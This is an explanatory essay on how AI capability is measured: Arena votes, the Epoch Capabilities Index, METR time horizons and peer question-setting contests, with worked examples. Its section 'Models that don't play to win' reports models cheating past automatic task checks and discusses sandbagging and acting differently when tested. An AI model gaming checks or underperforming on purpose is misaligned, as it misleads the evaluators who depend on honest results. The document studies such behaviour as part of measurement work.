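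Some evidence suggests that voters judged early models well. In *Chatbot Arena* (2024), Chiang, Zheng and colleagues had experts check a sample of votes, looking up facts where necessary. Voters agreed with the experts on 72% to 83% of them, while the experts agreed with each other on 79% to 90%. Huyen cites 81% agreement among people on another test. But the strongest model in the experts' sample was GPT-4 Turbo, which ranked below 260th on Arena's leaderboard by November 2026. Agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because people who fall for the same error agree with each other.

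The top of the current board is hard to interpret. Claude Fable 5.2 has a rating of 1502, one point below the stronger setting of Claude Opus 4.6, which joined the board nine months earlier. Voters may be missing a real improvement, or the two models may be equally good at everyday chat, which is what Arena says this board measures. If both models answer an easy question correctly, voters can choose only by taste. Huyen expects comparisons never to saturate while stronger models keep arriving, but a stronger model gains no rating advantage from prompts that its rivals already answer well.

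Harder prompts should help, and in November 2025 Arena added a leaderboard that uses only the most demanding 5.5% of prompts. Its ratings are less precise, because with 5.5% of the votes, a model's margin of error is about four times as wide.

That board selects expert-level prompts, but the voters are still whoever wrote them. A person who asks a hard medical question may be a specialist or a worried patient. The Arena data used in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) don't identify voters, so they can't be used to compare these groups. Scale AI's rival board classifies its users by education. A more direct test would give specialists the same pairs of answers as the public, along with time and tools to check them, and repeat this with each new generation of models. If the two groups increasingly disagreed, the public would be failing as a judge. The specialists might be reaching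 their limits too if they disagreed more and more with one another.

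## The Epoch Capabilities Index: benchmarks in the place of opponents

A vote on Arena counts the same whether or not the voter could tell which answer was right. A test with an answer key avoids that problem, but soon becomes too easy for the best models. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, therefore combines many tests (41, according to its *Overview*) into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). Google DeepMind funded that research, but Epoch runs the index independently.

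### From test scores to capability

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of a model with capability C on a benchmark with difficulty D as

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

This is the Rasch model from item response theory with one addition, the slope α. A whole benchmark takes the place of a single question, so a score of 70% counts much like a 7–3 win against an opponent of strength D. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises with capability. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes:

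| Capability | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Elo's formula has no such slope, because it assumes that a 100-point lead gives the same expected score against every opponent. One ECI point equals about 14 Elo points on WeirdML and 36 on ARC-AGI, so ECI points cannot be converted to Elo points at a single rate.

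Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores, without using release dates or computing power. As in chess, the results don't determine the scale's zero point. They don't determine its unit either, because doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope changes no prediction. Epoch sets both by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

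Ho and colleagues had instead set their scale by a benchmark, giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reading, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, so one of their units equals about 24 ECI points.

### Two tests and three models

Suppose models P and Q are the anchors, with scores of 130 and 150, and model R is new. There are two tests, and P has no score on the newer one.

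| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| P | 27% | – |
| Q | 73% | 12% |
| R | 88% | 50% |

The first step is to turn each score into the natural logarithm of its odds. On the old test, P's score becomes −1 and Q's becomes +1. The 20-point capability gap between P and Q therefore corresponds to a gap of two log-odds units, which gives the old test a slope of 0.1 and a difficulty of 140. R's 88% becomes +2, which puts R's capability at 160.

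Q and R now link the new test to the old one. Their scores on the new test convert to log-odds of −2 and 0, so a ten-point difference in capability corresponds to a difference of two in log-odds. This gives the new test a slope of 0.2 and a difficulty of 160. A later model that scores 88% on it gets a capability of 170 without taking the old test.

With only R, as with a single shared program in chess, we would not know the new test's unit, so the later model could be anywhere above 160.

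If R had scored 90% on the old test instead of 88%, R's capability would be 162. Q and R would then be 12 points apart, the new test would have a slope of 0.17, and the later model's capability would be 174. A two-point error in R's capability becomes a four-point error in the later model's. One more link of the same kind would raise the error to six points, even if every later score were exactly right.

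The real index is better protected because it uses several benchmark scores for each model. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about seven per model. When they repeated the fit 100 times on random subsets of the benchmarks, the frontier's rate of progress was usually between 0.43 and 0.64 of their units a year. The choice of benchmarks can therefore change the estimated rate by about a fifth in either direction.

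### An opponent that always loses

On the old test in the example, an improvement from 50% to 51% corresponds to 0.4 points of capability, while one from 98% to 99% corresponds to 7 points, or half a year of progress at the recent rate. A few badly worded questions could account for all of the second improvement. A saturated benchmark therefore gives an unreliable estimate of capability, just as games against an opponent who nearly always loses give an unreliable chess rating.

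Epoch gives such scores little weight. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark scatters around the expected value p with a standard deviation of

2σ√(p(1 − p)),

where σ is the standard deviation at a score of 50%. Luck in a match of n games has the same form, with n = 1/(4σ²). Epoch's starting guess for σ is about 0.1, which makes one benchmark result worth a match of 25 games, however many questions the benchmark contains. That is reasonable, because equally capable models differ in how well a particular test suits them, and more questions of the same kind would not remove the difference. With a slope of 0.1, the standard error in capability is 4 points at a score of 50% and 20 points at 99%.

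Epoch also leaves out any model with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%. Mistakes in the answer key are harder to deal with. If 3% of the old test's answers are wrong, a perfect model scores 97%, and the formula puts it at 175. Frequent draws limit chess ratings in a similar way.

A new benchmark is at first like an opponent that beats nearly every model. Ho and colleagues think their fit overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet. Later results should correct this, but until then the top of the scale depends on the benchmarks whose difficulty is least certain.

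### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of expert-level questions from many subjects. When Phan and colleagues published it in January 2025, the best model scored 8% on the full set. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools.

The odds of a correct answer grew 33-fold, while the best capability on Epoch's index rose from about 143 to 174. If we take the two exam scores at face value, the exam has a slope of about 0.11 and a difficulty of about 165. By the p(1 − p) rule, each question now gives 2.6 times as much information about the best model as it did in early 2025. Another year of progress at 14 points a year would raise the exam score to 93%, and each question would then give less information than it did in early 2025.

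This estimate is rough, partly because the later model had tools. If tools would also have helped the model of early 2025, the exam's true slope is lower. A model that can search the web might also find some of the exam's questions online.

The exam's makers have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reported 68% on it for Claude Opus 5.5 in October 2026. To tell from that score and Fable's 74.2% how far apart the two models are, we would need results from some models tested on both versions of the exam.

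### Leaked and targeted tests

Suppose a model has memorized the answers to 10% of a test's questions and does as well as before on the rest. On a test with a slope of 0.1, the leak has these effects:

| Score without the leak | Score with it | Apparent gain in capability |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14.5% | 12 |
| 50% | 55% | 2 |
| 90% | 91% | 1 |

Leaked answers distort the results most on hard tests, which also best distinguish frontier models. Scores on other tests dilute the effect. If every model had memorized the same answers, the fit would mostly lower the test's estimated difficulty and have little effect on the capability estimates. But a model trained before a test came out can't have memorized it, so a leak inflates the estimates for newer models relative to older ones.

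Developers can also train for a particular test without seeing its questions, much as chess programmers prepare openings against last year's programs. Ho and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing recent benchmarks for which at least one leading developer had published a score with recent benchmarks for which none had. Models came out 0.12 units higher on the first group, or about 3 ECI points. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences nearly as large, so the result is weak evidence of targeting. It doesn't rule out targeting either, because a published score is only a rough sign of what a developer trained for.

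Epoch AI acknowledges in its *FAQ* that developers may publish only their best scores or train for certain tests. It runs some benchmarks itself and collects results from independent leaderboards, which reduces selective reporting more than it reduces training for tests. The index's main page adds that developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, seem to train for benchmarks more aggressively. The index may therefore understate how far those models are behind closed ones.

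### What five points mean

Epoch gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174 in its newsletter of 11 November 2026. The previous high was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On 17 November Epoch reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with Fable 5.2.

Using data from 1 September, Epoch AI had estimated that the frontier was rising by 14 points a year. The rate had been 6 points a year until September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were released. The trend implied a frontier score of 168 in mid-November, and the 90% range for the next leading model was 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 was about five months ahead of the trend but still at the upper edge of the 90% range.

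Fable 5.2's five-point lead over GPT-6 Astra predicts different score gaps on different tests. If GPT-6 Astra scores 50% on a test, Fable 5.2 should score 60% if the test has WeirdML's slope and 74% if it has ARC-AGI's. The lead doesn't mean that Fable 5.2 is 3% more capable, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary.

Epoch describes the scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This is hard to check, and people's impressions don't always agree with the index. Many people were more impressed by the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 than by the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but in Ho and colleagues' fit the step to GPT-5 was nearly twice as large, although they had few scores for the oldest models.

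The overall score also doesn't show which skills a model is better or worse at. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and worse on GeoBench, which asks where a photograph was taken. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Epoch publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and a model can score 160 in mathematics and 155 overall.

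### Scores that move after release

Epoch fits all models and benchmarks together, so a new result for one model can change another model's score. Figures from press reports in the summer of 2026 can be compared with Epoch's September data. The first two early figures are from ProPakistani, and the third is from Smol AI.

| Model | First reported score | Score on 1 September |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 161 (June) | 162.5 |
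| GPT-5.5 Pro | 160 (June) | 161.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 159 (July) | 161.6 |

All three scores rose, the last by more than two months' worth of progress. Epoch may have added test results for these models, or new results for other models may have shifted the whole fit. The changes are within the stated margins of about ±3 points, and the models' order stayed the same.

Scores at the top of the scale also depend on the anchors. Fable 5.2 is 44 points above the lower anchor, while the anchors are 20 points apart. If new data made the gap between them 5% wider before rescaling, Fable 5.2 would drop from 174 to 172. Epoch says it may choose new calibration points in future.

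Some changes come from Epoch's rules. According to Aigazine's *Epoch AI Updates Capability Index with Stronger Benchmarking Method*, Epoch used to score each setting of a model separately and now takes the model's strongest result across settings. As with Meta's 27 variants on Arena, this raises scores slightly, and more so for models with many settings. Epoch also estimated error differently for its September trend than its current method page describes, so part of Fable's six-point lead over that trend could come from the change in method.

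### How far the likeness to engine lists goes

Benchmarks are in one way better opponents than chess programs, because a fixed set of questions doesn't vary with anyone's hardware. Models' scores still depend on the settings used to test them. Epoch keeps its own tests consistent, much as CCRL evens out computing time, but many of its outside results come from testers who gave different models different tools and instructions.

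Similar benchmarks cause the same problem as cloned players. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two would double its weight without adding any information. Fitting results on individual questions would avoid this, but many testers publish only the average score.

The index differs most from a chess rating list in where stronger opponents come from. A chess list gets them automatically, since each new program is an opponent for the next. Epoch has to wait for someone to write a harder test and establish the right answers. The fit can estimate a test's difficulty without human judgment, but it relies on the answer key being correct. If people can't write or check questions that the best models get wrong, the index will stop distinguishing between those models, even if Epoch adds more scores.

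### Whether capability has a good scale

*General capability*, a 2026 post on the EA Forum, argues that no existing measure shows how much more capable one model is than another. The order of the models may be about right, but the sizes of the gaps depend on the curve the index assumes. It uses the same S-shaped curve for every benchmark, changing only the position and slope.

Ho and colleagues' results support this point. They also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it explained 86.8% of the variation in scores, compared with 86.4% for the S-shaped curve. The two fit the data almost equally well, but going from 98% to 99% counts the same as going from 50% to 51% on the straight line and about 18 times as much on the curve.

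The post treats the choice of tests as a bigger problem than the choice of curve, which it considers fairly minor. People write benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time. Many of those released since 2024 test mathematics, programming and long chains of reasoning, which reasoning models are good at. The slopes of these newer benchmarks are on average about 1.5 times those of earlier ones. The apparent speed-up in 2024 may therefore come partly from a change in what the index measures. The fit can separate the effect of steeper tests from faster progress, but only if all the curves have the same shape.

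Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated* had compared the index with three other measures, including METR's time horizon, which rates models by how long the tasks they can complete take people. Progress also sped up on most of these measures, but not on WeirdML. The post replies that the others may share the same flaw, since they too moved to harder, steeper tests as models improved.

The acceleration is less certain than the straight lines on Epoch's chart suggest. When Ho and colleagues tried their detection method on simulated histories with no acceleration, it falsely detected acceleration 38% of the time. A better check would give models from 2023 and 2026 the same wide-ranging tests, chosen without regard to what recent models do well.

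The criticism also applies to chess ratings, but it rarely bothers chess players, because they mostly use ratings to predict results. The index can make predictions too. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explained an average of 81% of the variation in scores. It is a reasonable summary of how well models do on tests of this kind, but "14 points a year" does not measure a rate of progress in the way that 14 kilometers an hour measures speed.

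### More links and more than one scale

The worked example linked two tests through two models, which is far too few in practice. Costa (2026) found this in an audit of public evidence up to August 2026, reported in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*. Costa compared MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, with its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, using six models with scores on both. A slope of 1 between the two sets of scores would mean that the new test only shifts the old scale.

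| How scores are expressed | Slope between the tests |
|---|---|
| Logarithm of the odds | 0.98 |
| Normal curve | 1.04 |
| Plain percentages | 1.31 |
| Logarithm of the score | 1.98 |

On the first scale, which Epoch uses, the new test looks like a simple shift, but the 95% interval runs from 0.79 to 1.16, so the unit could be wrong by a fifth. Costa estimates that it would take 23 to 31 shared models to detect a 10% difference in unit, if their scores were as spread out and noisy as those in the audit's two links.

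Ho and colleagues' benchmarks have about 35 scores each on average, but the newest ones have fewer, and most of those are low. Costa recommends planning a panel of anchor models, chosen from different developers and from the whole range of earlier scores, and running each new version of a test on them. To do this, testers would have to keep old models running, as SSDF's members did with their old chess computers.

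According to *Epoch AI*, a set of outside notes, Anthropic built its own version of the index by taking Epoch's code and adding hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. Both versions use the same formula, but their scores can't be compared directly because too few results connect the private benchmarks to the public ones.

Costa also found that a single testing program had produced 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit. Results from one source can share the same error, so Costa argues for using several kinds of measurement side by side, such as cost, reliability and effects on real work, rather than averaging them into a single score.

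*A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* keeps the index's method but gives each model four scores, including one for scientific knowledge and one for work as an agent. It also places groups of people on each axis. By its estimates, models have passed every human group in scientific knowledge, while human experts still lead in "fluid intelligence". But four of its ten runs converged on a second solution that placed the human groups slightly differently. This shifted the dates at which models overtake people by months or years, so human reference points don't guarantee a stable scale.

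AGI-Elo, a system that Shuo Sun and colleagues published in 2025, rates both models and individual test cases in vision, language and action tasks. Solving a case counts as a win for the model. The spread of the cases' ratings shows how far a model is from mastering the whole task, which an average score can hide. If a model solves every case, though, the results set only a lower limit on its rating.

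## Task time horizons: human working time as the unit

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures capability in hours of human working time. Unlike a point on Epoch's index, an hour has a meaning outside the scale. A model's *time horizon* is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon of the best models had been doubling about every seven months.

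A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model works for two hours. When models succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people.

### Timing people

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people it hires to attempt them have about five years of experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. For most tasks, a task's length is the geometric mean of the successful completion times. Suppose three people try a task, one gives up, and the others finish in 3 hours and 5 hours 20 minutes. The task's length is then √(3 × 5⅓) = 4 hours.

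The people whose working times METR uses have never seen the project before, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project would be faster.

### From raw results to a horizon

METR then fits a curve to each model's results. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives the chance that a model with horizon h succeeds at a task of length t as

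1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))),

where β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks of each of four lengths:

| Human time | Successes | Log-odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 88 | +2 |
| 1 hour | 73 | +1 |
| 4 hours | 50 | 0 |
| 16 hours | 27 | −1 |

Each fourfold increase in length lowers the log-odds by one, so β is 1 / ln 4, or 0.72. The model's horizon is 4 hours, where the curve crosses 50%. METR also reports the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which here is 4 × (1/4)^(1/β) hours, or 35 minutes.

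Real results are less tidy, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. It always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### People set the scale but don't judge

This is the Rasch model again, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty of the task. Epoch has to estimate each benchmark's difficulty from the models' own scores, but METR uses the time people take. That fixes the origin and the unit of the scale. It also lets METR fit each model separately, so adding a new model can't change the horizons of older ones, whereas it can change older scores on Epoch's index or a chess rating list.

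The people METR times only have to finish the task. They don't have to be as good as the model or able to tell whether its answer is right, so they can serve as a reference point for far longer as models improve than a grandmaster playing Stockfish or a visitor voting on Arena.

Equal steps in the logarithm of human time may not be equal steps in difficulty for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, then rose steadily. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models' horizons could grow quickly between 2 and 30 minutes with little real improvement.

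The unit also changed between versions of the test. In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, and most of the new estimates fell within the earlier margins of error. If human time fixed the unit completely, a doubling of the horizon on the old version would correspond to a doubling on the new one. Costa compared seven systems on both versions and found that it corresponded to a 2.3-fold increase (95% interval 2.0 to 2.6).

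### When models outrun the tasks

METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) already described the larger set as nearly saturated. That month METR estimated a horizon of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, then lowered the estimate to 12 hours in March after correcting a mistake in its fitting method. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gave a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) and did not take the 12-hour figure literally.

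METR's note shows how much the estimate depends on choices in the analysis:

| Analysis | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| As published | 12 hours |
| Treating every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Leaving out tasks that are public | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Capping human times at 8 hours | 10 to 11 hours |
| Correcting for errors in human times | about 8 hours, very uncertain |

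In the second row, giving the model extra successes oddly lowers its horizon. A few failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve fall slowly, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter length. In the third row, most of the drop comes from a handful of machine-learning research tasks on which the model did very well.

Extrapolation makes these problems worse. Suppose a stronger model succeeds at 88% of four-hour tasks and 73% of 16-hour tasks, and the test has no longer tasks. If we plot the log-odds of success against the logarithm of task length, a line through the two results reaches 50% at 64 hours. If the model had scored 68% on the 16-hour tasks, its estimated horizon would be 37 hours, and if it had scored 78%, about 180.

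In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November it published new estimates, which included much longer tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year, compared with about 3.3-fold at the original doubling time of seven months.

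METR also added more open-ended tasks, on which the models did worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A program can't check this kind of work, so people have to judge the answers again, which removes the main advantage of the time horizon.

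Another response keeps human hours as the unit but lets people work with the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model, with help from either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This method doesn't require anyone to finish the task alone. But the pilot covered only one task, and the method would stop working if the model needed so little help that the person's hours no longer affected the result.

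### Twice the earlier pace at Anthropic

METR has also studied progress from inside a company. From August to October 2026, a team equal to about two and a half full-time staff examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed some 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives these figures:

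| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |
| Anthropic's models on the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| All developers' models on the index | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

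A ratio of two rates doesn't depend on the index's origin or unit, but to interpret it we have to assume that a point represents the same amount of skill everywhere on the scale. *General capability* disputes that assumption.

METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, but calls this judgment very uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration.

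Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the missing material includes METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. When CCRL's testers doubted their draw model, they could run the same games through another rating program, but outsiders can't reanalyze redacted data. METR says that much of this data had several plausible interpretations.

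Mowshowitz reports that including private data on recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 times the earlier pace. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed its early warning threshold.

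### Where the human times give out

Human times take a lot of labor to collect. Timing three people on each of 30 tasks that take 40 hours would require 3,600 hours of skilled work, nearly two years for one person, and some attempts would fail. METR therefore relies more on estimated times for long tasks, which matter most for measuring the newest models.

Timings and estimates are both imprecise. By METR's analysis, 80% of single timings are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates are within a factor of four. Averaging two people's times reduces the factor for timings to about two. Tasks with overestimated times are also more likely to end up among the longest, so the errors don't cancel out at the top of the range. METR's rough correction for this lowers the horizons of frontier models by about 30%, but METR can't rule out any reduction from zero to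 60%.

Failed attempts cause an error in the other direction. If half the people who try a task give up, the times of those who finish understate its difficulty. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that counting failures raised horizons by 28% to 47%. If nobody finishes a task, METR's researchers have to estimate how long it would take, but a task that no person could ever finish has no true time to estimate.

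The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler found that an error as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If everyone METR timed took twice as long as a typical expert, the origin of the scale would be wrong and every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would not change.

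An error that grows with task length would change the unit as tasks get longer. Suppose METR timed stronger people on the harder tasks, so that a task recorded as 16 hours would take the people who did the one-hour tasks 32 hours. The recorded rise from 1 to 16 hours is four doublings, but measured by the people who did the one-hour tasks, it would be a rise from 1 to 32 hours, or five doublings. The true doubling time would then be 20% shorter. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

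A different definition of the horizon depends even more on who was timed. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* defines it as the task length at which a model's success rate crosses people's. The result in the title is about 7.4 billion hours, or more than 90,000 working lives. If better-motivated people could do about twice as well on METR's longest tasks, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 by this definition would be 36 minutes. When two curves run close together, a small change in either one can move the crossing point a long way.

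### Levels defined by how many people would succeed

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, object that METR's scale rests on a very specific group of people. They propose using the whole world's population as the reference. If a share p of all people would succeed at a task, its level is

−log_B(p),

where B is the factor by which the share falls from one level to the next. With B at 10 and a population of 8 billion, the levels look like this:

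| Level | Share who would succeed | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 800 million |
| 3 | 0.1% | 8 million |
| 5 | 0.001% | 80,000 |
| 9.9 | about 1 in 8 billion | 1 |
| 12 | 1 in a trillion | 0.008 |

Nobody has tested the whole world's population, so Romero and colleagues start from published results on school and cognitive tests. They describe the people who took each test to a language model and ask it to estimate how everyone else would do. Another model grades what each question demands on 18 scales, such as reasoning and various kinds of knowledge. They then use the human results to set B for each scale. When they checked the method on subgroups whose results they knew, the best versions had low errors and mostly kept questions in the right order. They found that current AI is further ahead of people in knowledge than in other abilities.

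The human data run out long before level 9.9. A random sample of 1,000 people would include about ten who could do a level 2 task, but would have only a 1% chance of including anyone who could do a level 5 task. Testers could look for experts instead, but would then need to know how rare those experts are. The upper levels therefore depend on the language model's estimates and on the assumption that B stays constant.

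Beyond level 9.9, the expected number of people who would succeed is less than one. The level could still describe a probability, since a person might succeed by extraordinary luck, but no feasible test could measure it. If nobody can do either of two tasks, human results can't show which is harder. We could still rank the tasks by what their grading rules require, and test models on both, but human performance would no longer determine the size of a level.

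Lucky guesses also matter at the bottom of the scale. If a question has four possible answers, a quarter of people would be right by guessing, so by this formula the question's level could never be above 0.6, however hard it was. Such a scale needs questions whose answers are hard to guess, or a correction for guessing.

METR's scale has a similar limit. A working life is about 80,000 hours, so no one person could complete a longer task to show how long it takes. A team might finish it, but the team's total hours would depend on how well its members divided the work.

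### Models that don't play to win

A chess engine always plays to win and can win only by beating its opponent under the rules, but an AI model may pass a task's automatic check without doing the work. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that a review of GPT-5's reasoning found many cases of cheating. On tasks longer than eight hours in the 2026 set, reviewers judged at least 16% of the runs scored as successes to be illegitimate, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

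METR has people review suspicious runs and correct the scores, but they may miss some cheating. The model in the earlier example succeeds at 88% of four-hour tasks and 73% of 16-hour tasks. If 16% of its successes on the 16-hour tasks were undetected cheating, its true success rate on those tasks would be 61%, and its horizon would fall from 64 hours to 24.

A model that suspects it is being tested may also behave differently than in ordinary use, or do badly on purpose. SSDF never had to consider whether a chess computer was losing deliberately, but METR had to consider this for GPT-5 and judged it unlikely after reviewing the model's reasoning. Repeating a test wouldn't settle the question, because a model that held back every time would score consistently.

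## Models that set questions for one another

Epoch and METR rely on people to write harder tasks, while a chess rating list gains a harder opponent whenever a stronger program joins. In 2026 several research groups tried to build a similar pool of AI models by having the models write questions for one another.

Mathematicians once competed this way. In 1535 Antonio Maria Fior challenged Niccolò Tartaglia, and each set the other thirty problems. Tartaglia solved all of Fior's, and Fior solved none. *The Token Games* (Henniger and Poesia, 2026) points out that spectators could check who had won without knowing the mathematics behind the solutions.

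### Questions only the author can answer

A model could win such a contest by asking "What number am I thinking of?" Making it write down the answer beforehand wouldn't prevent this, because no solver could work out the number.

A factoring puzzle is harder to rule out, because anyone can check the answer with one multiplication. The model setting the question multiplies two large prime numbers and asks for the factors. Finding them may take more computing than any test allows, so a win shows only that this model already knew the primes.

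Questions without a checkable answer need a judge. When the players are the strongest models available, the judge is either one of them or weaker than some of them. *Measuring Intelligence Beyond Human Scale* (Han, Moschopoulos and colleagues, 2026) adds that a model can be good at solving problems but bad at judging solutions, and that a model acting as judge may favor a certain style or models from its own family.

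### SepaRank: a reward for dividing the solvers

Han and colleagues at Princeton propose SepaRank, a contest with no judge. One model, the author, writes a yes-or-no question and secretly commits to an answer. Each model on a panel then gives the probability that the committed answer is yes. The author scores higher the further apart those probabilities are.

A summary of the paper by arxiviq, in *measuring intelligence beyond human*, gives the author's reward as

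4 × the variance of the stated probabilities.

This is 0 if all the solvers give the same probability and 1 if half of them give 0% and the other half 100%. A solver that gives yes a probability of p loses (1 − p)² points if the committed answer is yes and p² if it is no. This penalty is the Brier score, which was invented for weather forecasts. If a solver's estimate for yes is 70%, reporting 70% minimizes its expected penalty, so it gains nothing by exaggerating.

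Here is how four questions would do with a panel of five well-calibrated solvers, meaning solvers whose 70% predictions come true 70% of the time:

| Question | Stated probabilities of yes | Author's reward |
|---|---|---|
| One that every solver can answer | 99% from all five | 0 |
| "Is the number I'm thinking of even?" | 50% from all five | 0 |
| "Does the smaller factor of this huge number end in 1 or 3?" | 50% from all five | 0 |
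| One that only the stronger solvers can answer | 90%, 90%, 90%, 10%, 10% | 0.61 |

The second and third questions would win a duel for the model that set them, but they score no points here. This protection fails if solvers are badly calibrated, because they may then disagree confidently about something none of them can know. In the trial, GPT-4o mini favored the wrong answer 40% of the time but still gave confident estimates. Its average loss was 0.388, compared with the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%.

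An author can also magnify a small difference between solvers by asking whether 20 statements are all true. Suppose half the panel is 99% sure of each statement and the other half is 90% sure. A question about one statement earns the author 0.008. A question about all 20 earns 0.48, because the two halves' probabilities become 82% and 12%. Han and colleagues didn't see any model do this, and they think it may be a legitimate way to make a question harder. Still, the reward has no fixed unit, because the apparent gap between two solvers depends on how the author combines statements into questions.

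### The trial and the false answers

Han and colleagues tested 11 models from five companies in ten games of 20 rounds. Every model wrote one question per round for a panel of five others. To save money, the researchers ran the models at their lowest reasoning setting or with no reasoning. In one version of the contest, each question was a short computer program that returned 0 or 1. In the other, the models could write any question in plain language.

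GPT-5.5 came first in the program version, followed by GPT-5.4. The final ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with the models' average scores on ordinary benchmarks. Its correlation with individual benchmarks ranged from 0.61 to 0.95.

These figures are high, but the models ranged from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5.5, and most reasonable tests would rank such different models roughly correctly. In the plain-language version, the gap between the top two models was too small to distinguish from chance. The comparison also covers only models that ordinary benchmarks can still measure.

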